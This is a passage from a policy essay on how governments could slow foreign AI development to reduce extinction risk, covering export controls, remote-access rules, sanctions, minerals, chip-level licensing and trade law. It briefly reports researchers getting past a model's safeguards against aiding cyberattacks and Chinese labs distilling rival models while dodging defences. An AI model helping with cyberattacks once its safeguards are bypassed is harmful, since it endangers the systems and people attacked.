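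The missile example is a poor analogy for superintelligence. NATO could credibly threaten to keep its missiles because they did not endanger everyone in NATO. A government that believes its own superintelligence would probably kill its citizens cannot credibly threaten to build it. The rival would have to doubt either the threat or the sincerity of the government's fear.

A government that stops training larger models keeps its other leverage. It still has its existing models, chip factories, market and money, and it can go on withholding chips from a rival that refuses to stop. But it loses time, and if the six-month estimate of its lead is right, a rival that keeps training would catch up fairly soon. The government would therefore do better to announce a pause of a few months, renewable if the rival joins.

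An AI pause would be harder to trust than either nuclear pause, because a halt in AI training isn't visible from abroad. Each superpower could detect most of the other's nuclear tests with its own instruments. If American companies stopped training tomorrow, Chinese officials would have only the companies' word for it, and would place little trust in the pause until Chinese inspectors could verify it.

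## Export controls on chips, chipmaking tools, computing services and models

An export control stops sales of what a rival would need to develop AI. It doesn't require the rival's trust or consent, whereas a pause at home achieves little abroad unless the rival trusts it. The United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to AI hardware since October 2022. Its reasons were military and commercial, but its experience is the best evidence of what a government trying to prevent extinction could expect from the same measures.

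### How denial works at each layer

A ban on selling finished chips forces the target state's data centres to stop growing or to grow with worse hardware. Installed chips keep working for years, so the ban takes effect slowly. Chip designers also make chips that perform as well as the rules allow.

Export controls can also cover high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers place stacks of this memory beside it. A Chinese company that can make a decent processor still needs these stacks to build a competitive AI chip. A ban on exporting them therefore holds back Huawei, which designs its own processors, as well as companies that would rather buy from Nvidia.

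Controls on chipmaking tools limit a country's ability to make its own chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes fine circuits on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. A chip factory also needs machines for etching, coating and inspection, along with spare parts and visiting engineers, so suppliers can hamper a factory even after selling it the equipment. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises an argument by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie that the United States should concentrate on tools, because limits on chips restrict what China can buy today while limits on tools restrict what it can make for years. A government that expects superintelligence within two years would give priority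 to limits on chips instead.

A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them by renting them in another country, such as Malaysia, and sending its data over the internet. Rented computing is the quickest supply to cut off.

A model can be exported as a file of weights or as an online service. Blocking foreign access to the service also hinders distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. A person familiar with the company said that Moonshot switched to distilling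 from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic and OpenAI improved their defences. A block on distillation therefore requires every leading laboratory to take part, and it does not restrict access to open-weight models.

### How American law reaches foreign-made goods

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers elsewhere in Asia. The United States claims authority over many of these goods through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software, or essential factory equipment derived from such technology.

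If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to deliver it when the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list. This applies even if no American handles the chip, because TSMC's factory contains American machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covers almost the whole industry. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that since 2023 the licence requirement has also applied worldwide when the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

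American law normally exempts foreign products if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. The latest rule on data centres has no such exemption, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Foreign companies comply because they need American machines and customers, and because the US government can blacklist them if they refuse, but their governments are less content. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, the first American rules dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. Both later adopted their own controls on chipmaking tools. The United States widened its list of restricted tools in 2023, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A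 government that applies its export rules to foreign companies without its allies' agreement risks losing their help with the machines that only they can supply.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that kept the calculating speed but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, which also stopped buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker for training models but good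 at running finished ones.

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The rule also included the first control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

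Trump's policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who persuaded the president that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. The administration later allowed sales of the stronger H200 in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. On 19 November 2026, it restricted the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

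Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At the speeds in the earlier example, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to finish a 10²⁶-operation training run.

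National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out several other provisions:

- Chips already abroad come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company. Data centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days.
- Separate sites count as one if they share workloads.
- Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers.
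- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.
- BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The legal basis for restricting rentals of computing power is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that such rentals were not exports, since nothing was shipped to the customer. The agency had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over them, but Congress has not passed it. A government that plans to rely on this measure in an emergency would be wise to get the law passed first.

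### Barring foreigners from a model

On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict access to particular AI models for the first time. In a letter that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

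The government acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The government soon lifted the Fable 5 ban too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

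Lutnick's letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). It is unsettled whether those powers cover online use of a model. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) points out that the model stays on American servers while foreign users send it questions, so it is hard to say what has been exported.

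The order shows that a government can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. But it would do little to prevent extinction, because it restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train more powerful ones. Its main effect on development might have been in the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70 percent, and a lasting ban would have barred many of these employees from using their own companies' best models.

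The order also gave competitors a selling point. The day after the order, Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as something no government could take away from users. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the episode "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage.

### How rules against extinction would differ

The idea of controlling AI through compute came partly from researchers who worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. The Cairo Review's essay describes how officials and think tanks in Washington narrowed the focus to China around 2021 and 2022. The resulting rules address competition and security. BIS has described its 2022 and 2023 controls as limits on China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's advanced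 AI and impair its chip industry.

The current export rules sort buyers mainly by where they are headquartered, and in the five newly restricted countries they exempt American companies. That makes sense for a government that wants American companies to win. A government that fears losing control of AI would have to restrict large training runs by anyone, including American and allied companies. It would also have no reason to sell H200s for a share of the proceeds, since a fee doesn't make the additional computing power less dangerous.

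A government worried about extinction could also license chips for running approved models in hospitals or factories, under monitoring, but refuse licenses for frontier training. The November rule exempts only systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. The government would also need to address open-weight releases, because the abandoned control on weights applied only to closed models.

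Most importantly, the target state would need a way to regain its supplies. The restraining state would lift the controls in stages if the target accepted a cap or halt on AI development and let inspectors verify it. Under the November rule, BIS considers how well each of the five countries controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement, but not whether the country regulates dangerous AI development.

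Senator Sanders's data centre moratorium bill, which has not passed, would tie American chip exports to the buyer country's AI laws. It would be poorly suited to preventing extinction, because a country with strict limits on frontier AI could still fail its conditions on profit-sharing and union jobs. A bill that required only training caps, inspections and incident reports would give foreign governments a clearer choice, provided the United States had adopted the same rules.

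### How far behind Chinese models are

If the controls worked well, Chinese models should have fallen behind American ones. Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days later open models reached the same benchmark scores as closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's estimates for overall capability and for cyberattack and defence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models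 are now just 4 months behind*.

| What was compared | When | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Overall benchmark score | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Cyber skills | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
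| Cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

After four years of controls, the gap was only months, and there is no sign that it widened steadily as the rules tightened. The controls may still have mattered, since Chinese laboratories might have caught up or taken the lead without them. Access to chips does not fully explain the gap either. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although American export controls do not restrict which chips Amazon can buy.

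A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving fast. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. A recent change to the index's tests had put Chinese models at a slight disadvantage, but this explained only part of the gap. Including American companies' unreleased models would make the gap larger.

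Lags of three to seven months are too short to reassure a government that fears extinction, but they reflect conditions in which the follower can learn from the leader's models. If the leader stopped, the follower might slow down considerably, though no measurement so far shows by how much.

### Rented chips, smuggled chips and unwanted chips

Reports about the November rule suggest that cutting off rented computing hurts AI companies sooner than banning chip sales. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents most of its training power and prefers foreign suppliers. People familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that losing all its overseas computing could stretch its usual six months between major releases to twelve or more. Its next flagship model might then appear around the middle of 2027. If a company three months behind the leaders takes twelve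 months over a step that used to take six, it will end up about nine months behind if the leaders keep their pace.

These are forecasts from unnamed insiders, and the rule has loopholes that determined customers will try to use. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but it has been looking for computing power in Europe. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, and existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The full effect will not be visible before then, and it will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

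Smuggling weakens the ban on chip sales. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in the summer of 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. At about $31,000 each, that would buy 32,000 H100s, as many as the training run in the earlier example needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The real number was probably lower, because smugglers charge more and also sell newer, more expensive chips. The buyers were also many separate firms. Even so, a few months of smuggling on this scale could supply a frontier project if the target state gathered the chips in one place.

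The same article found that the shortage hurt Chinese companies most in running their models. Moonshot admitted in July 2025 that its Kimi K2 was very slow because so many people were using it. This matters for extinction risk because a laboratory that wants AI to do its research has to run thousands of copies at once. A country that can train an excellent model but can't run many copies will automate research more slowly.

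China has also turned down chips it was allowed to buy. In August 2025 Beijing warned its companies against Nvidia's H20. Phenomenal World links this partly to Lutnick's televised remark that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing later discouraged purchases of the H200 too, although it was better than the available Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not sprinting towards AGI, because if it were, it would take the better chip. That is a reasonable inference about 2026, but Beijing may also have accepted slower progress now so that nobody could cut off its supply later. Either way, a restraining state can't assume that the target state would have bought every chip withheld from it.

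### How much delay slower growth in compute buys

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows what restricting compute can achieve. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 times the training compute of today's best models. If the target state's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

ln 100 / ln *g*.

At fourfold yearly growth, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. If export controls cut growth to twofold a year, it takes 6.6 years, a delay of 3.3 years.

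But algorithms improve too. If they improve by a factor *a* each year, progress compounds at *g* × *a*. With the threefold algorithmic progress of the earlier examples, the wait is ln 100 / ln 12 without controls and ln 100 / ln 6 with them:

| | Compute grows fourfold | Compute grows twofold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms stand still | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | Under 9 months |

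Controls that halve the growth rate therefore delay the target state much less than they first appear to. Even controls that stopped all growth in its training compute would delay it by 2.3 years, because threefold algorithmic progress would still bring it to the same capability level in 4.2 years.

The calculation treats algorithms and compute as independent, which understates the effect of export controls. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and AI systems that do research need chips to run. If a shortage of chips also cut algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold, the delay would be almost 18 months. But the target state can copy methods that foreigners publish, which would reduce the effect of the shortage on its progress.

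The value of a nine-month delay depends on how people use it. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in the earlier example, a delay of just under nine months lowers a 15 percent risk to about 13.9 percent. The full 3.3 years would lower it to 10.6 percent. Both figures assume that the restraining state's own laboratories also wait.

### Substitutes, efficiency and lost leverage

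Critics argue that export controls create the industry they are meant to prevent, because Chinese chipmakers that could not compete with Nvidia gain a captive market once it leaves. So far the Chinese substitutes have disappointed. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). More than a year later, Triolo told VOA that China's industry still struggled to supply enough computing power for training. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

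Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign controls over time. If Chan is right, export controls suit a government that thinks superintelligence is close. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, the same controls may leave the target state with a complete chip industry and no reason to comply with foreign suppliers' demands. Controls on chipmaking tools make denial work for longer, but they also give the target state the strongest motive to build its own tools.

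Efficiency gains are a harder problem for export controls. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* describes how Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, came close to the best Western models in July 2026 with about 300 employees and too few chips. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that scarcity pushed the company to find better methods. Dylan Patel, a hardware analyst, agrees that talent made up for much of the shortage, but adds that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, a route the November rule has since narrowed. Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory could do if it were cut off from chips altogether.

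Defenders of the controls also point out that efficient methods work for everyone, so the side with more chips stays ahead. This is a good answer if the government's goal is to win, but better methods also bring both sides closer to the dangerous system, which is what a government that fears extinction wants to prevent.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 prompted a similar dispute. DeepSeek reported training on H800s, a slightly weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It may therefore have obtained American chips legally, because the early rules drew the line in the wrong place. Later rules moved it. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility when it argues that either DeepSeek managed without American chips, so the ban was pointless, or it obtained them illegally, so the ban was ineffective.

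Cutting off chip sales also uses up leverage. A government that sells the target state a million chips a year can threaten to stop, but once it has stopped, it can only offer to start again. Huang made a similar argument for selling the H20. Beijing has shown little interest in such an offer, but the Chinese company Moonshot was willing to pay $150 million for access to better chips. An offer to resume sales is therefore still useful in bargaining, though it appeals more to Chinese companies than to the officials who would have to agree to a halt to AI development.

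The spread of open-weight models is a more troubling side effect for a government worried about extinction. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to run the models for customers themselves. If so, the controls have helped bring about the release of capable models that nobody can withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which makes it harder to persuade those countries to join a ban.

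The Cairo Review's essay goes further and warns that the controls will prevent any international agreement on AI safety, cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and provoke Chinese restrictions on minerals. Events in 2026 do not support the claim that the controls rule out any agreement, since Washington and Beijing opened their AI dialogue and agreed on the incident channel while the controls were in force, though the talks have produced no limits.

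### Chips that report their location or switch themselves off

Customs checks at the border don't show where a chip goes afterwards, so the restraining state could require manufacturers to build in a way to check its location. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed this for exported AI chips.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of signals. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly is not in China. The test works less well in Hanoi, which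 is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. It can also fail if someone extracts the secret key, and it does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

Remote disabling would give the restraining state more power. The manufacturer could build in a shutdown command, but a smuggler could block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. A more robust design would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, for example every month. The restraining state could then shut down a foreign data centre by withholding licences, without sending anyone there and much faster than a sales ban would take effect. This would also solve part of the breakout problem, because the target state could no longer count on being able to use the chips it had already bought.

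This is why buyers distrust the idea. A hospital, a bank or an army would depend on a foreign government's permission to keep its computers running, and a hacker who stole the licensing key could shut them all down. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or disabled. Nvidia denied this, but within weeks Chinese officials warned against buying its chips. Allies have similar worries, and the order against Anthropic showed them how suddenly Washington can act.

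Control mechanisms built into chips would work better under an agreement than if one country installed them secretly. Engineers from both countries could inspect the design, and each chip could require a licence signed by both governments. Small groups of chips could be exempt, so that ordinary users would have little to fear. Even then, the mechanisms would not cover the millions of older chips that lack the hardware, and only Beijing could make Huawei build it into new ones.

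## Sanctions, raw materials and market access, and what smaller states can do

Most countries make neither AI chips nor the machines that produce them, so their governments have no chip sales to stop. They can still freeze an AI company's money, close their market to its products, withhold materials it needs or hire its researchers. States that do control chips can use the same measures alongside export controls.

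### Frozen assets and blocked finance

An asset freeze forbids people and banks in the country that imposes it from dealing with a listed company or releasing its property. The United States used one against five Chinese companies on 19 October 2026. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had taken more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that the State Department also listed MiraclePlus, a start-up investor it accused of funding Zhisuan, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. According to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, Americans may not buy significant amounts of the listed funds' shares or debt, and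 American banks may not handle their payments.

Two of those funds raise money in yuan, so losing access to dollars may do them little harm. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) explains that the law also covers only the theft of American trade secrets. A government that feared extinction would need a law that let it sanction companies for dangerous training runs, even if they stole no trade secrets.

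Secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party, reach much further. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online debate from 2014, Eric Lorber describes how the US Treasury told European and Asian companies that they could do business in American financial markets or in Iran, but not both, and many left Iran. Under similar sanctions on AI, a Malaysian data centre that rented computing power to Moonshot, or a bank that handled the payments, would face the same choice. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that he was considering sanctions on Moonshot. The same threat from Britain or Canada would sway few companies, because most can manage without pounds or Canadian dollars.

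Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, quotes a research review that found sanctions usually have large and often long-lasting effects on targets but small, brief ones on senders. That finding comes mostly from cases where large economies sanctioned much smaller ones, whereas China can retaliate. A week after the October sanctions, its commerce ministry published draft rules against foreign companies that infringe Chinese trade secrets. *Sanctions Update* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Steptoe, says the ministry could stop such companies from investing in China, trading with it or sending staff there.

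Limits on investment stop money before it reaches a company. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train AI systems with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors miss the profits, and the government imposing the limits loses insight into what the companies are doing. Chinese companies can still raise money from their own state or on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where two of MiraclePlus's best-known start-ups are considering listings. Some smaller states are also large investors. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and could sell its stakes in AI developers. But selling existing shares takes no money from a company, because another investor buys them, so the fund would have more effect by refusing to buy new ones.

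### Keeping foreign AI out of the market

A government that closes its market to a developer cuts the revenue that pays for the next model. Public contracts are the easiest place to start, because a government can choose its own suppliers. On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Steptoe reports that the order also covers tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code, and that companies selling to the agencies must keep DeepSeek out of their own systems.

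A month later, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed extending the rule to all Chinese-developed models. The main proposals in their report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, would have federal agencies and contractors stop using the models for government work, have operators of critical infrastructure remove them from sensitive functions, and bar spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. The chairs were concerned about security and dependence on China, not extinction. Their proposals had no legal force in early December but already had some effect. The coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

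A country that shuts out foreign AI models raises costs for its own companies. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites the chairs' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that ratio, a start-up that spends $10,000 a month on Chinese models would pay $300,000 for the same usage of American ones. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

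A general ban would also be hard to enforce because anyone can download the models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC an outright ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Shutting a developer out of a market does little to slow it if it gives its weights away, because it earns nothing from the downloads it would lose. Exclusion would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic more, since they depend on revenue from paid access. But a smaller country that shut them out would have to do without the best AI systems while its competitors kept them.

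The European Union has a market large enough to try setting conditions on access. Its AI Act sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models who want to sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, doubts that the law will bind them. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he points to repeated delays in enforcement and expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the American government for help.

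### Withholding minerals and components

China has shown what a state can gain by withholding raw materials. It supplied 99 percent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). It also dominates the processing of heavy rare earths, which are used in strong magnets, electric cars and guidance systems. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. Most observers saw the ban as a response to new American chip controls.

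In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for seven rare earths. On 9 October it also claimed authority over goods made abroad. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) explains that a company in a third country would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product with more than 0.1 percent Chinese material, or one made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The rule resembled the American rule that requires TSMC to ask Washington for a licence. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

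The two presidents agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut tariffs and, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. China had used its minerals to loosen the kind of technology controls that a state trying to restrain foreign AI would rely on.

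Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) report two short extensions in November 2026:

| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | In force |
| Ban on selling them to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
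| Ban on sales to American military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider controls, including the 0.1 percent rule (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The trade truce also expires on the second date. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, so neither suspension is secure.

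Withholding minerals harms the exporting country. Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row in 2025, and Western governments began funding their own mines and refineries, though Tom's Hardware expected none to produce much within a year. Withholding minerals is also a poorly targeted way to slow AI. Gallium is used mainly in power electronics and radio equipment, and heavy rare earths in motors, so a shortage would affect carmakers at least as much as AI laboratories.

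Few smaller states have anything comparable to withhold, but some make components that chip factories need. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea bought almost entirely from Japanese companies. Japan cited security, but South Korea saw the controls as revenge for a court ruling on wartime forced labour. Korean chip factories kept running and found other suppliers, and the Korean government paid for domestic production. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, lost much of their best market. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A state can probably use such a measure only once, and should save it for when a delay of months matters.

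### China's controls on its own AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that exporters could not sell the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. They would need a licence to sell the core technology of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), which include Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. They would also need one for models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

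The draft exempts technology already published as open source and promises automatic licences for much open-source work. The list was not yet final in early December, but its registration requirement took effect at once. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must now register exports of all 40 technologies in advance, which no earlier revision of the list required.

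China's commerce ministry justified its draft AI export controls with concerns that a government worried about extinction would recognise. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson mentions AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself, and the need to keep AI under human control. But the draft restricts where Chinese technology goes and leaves Chinese laboratories free to make it more capable. Officials in Beijing will soon have a register of the country's most advanced models, which may be the draft's main value for restraint, because they would need it if they ever agreed to limit those models.

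### Hiring the target state's researchers

Offers of visas, salaries and interesting work can draw researchers out of a foreign AI programme without breaking any law. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that poverty would not drive them to sell their skills to states that wanted nuclear weapons. The programme depended on Russia's consent, whereas a government that wants to keep its AI researchers can forbid them to travel or match the foreign offer.

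In 1950 the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of communist sympathies. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. Visa rules that push foreign AI researchers out of American laboratories could help rivals in the same way.

The cost of recruitment depends on how many researchers a government needs to hire. Hiring 100 leading researchers at $10 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, which a middle-sized country could afford. Losing them might set back a single company badly, but it would do less to a country like China, where others would fill the vacant jobs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says China has about half of the world's AI developers. A government that fears extinction also has to keep its recruits out of frontier development, because the danger would remain if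 they joined a competing laboratory. Safety research and specialised medical AI are safer alternatives, but the most ambitious researchers may not want to work on them.

### The security exception in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to treat one another's goods equally and, with some exceptions, not to ban imports or exports. Most of the measures above would break those promises unless they were justified under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. This article lets a member do what "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or supplies for armed forces, or is taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The parallel agreement on services, which would cover most online AI, has a similar clause.

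For decades governments disagreed about whether a state could simply declare that the clause applied. A WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, that judges may check whether an emergency exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of one, or a comparable crisis between or within states. Fear that foreign laboratories will build an uncontrollable AI does not obviously fit that description, though a government could argue that superintelligence is a military matter.

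Another exception, Article XX, suits the extinction argument better because it allows measures necessary to protect human life, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries. A government could make a respectable case if it banned frontier training at home and refused to trade with foreign developers who do the same work. It would probably lose if it let its own laboratories continue that work, as China did in 2014 when it defended limits on rare-earth exports as conservation while its own industry kept privileged access.

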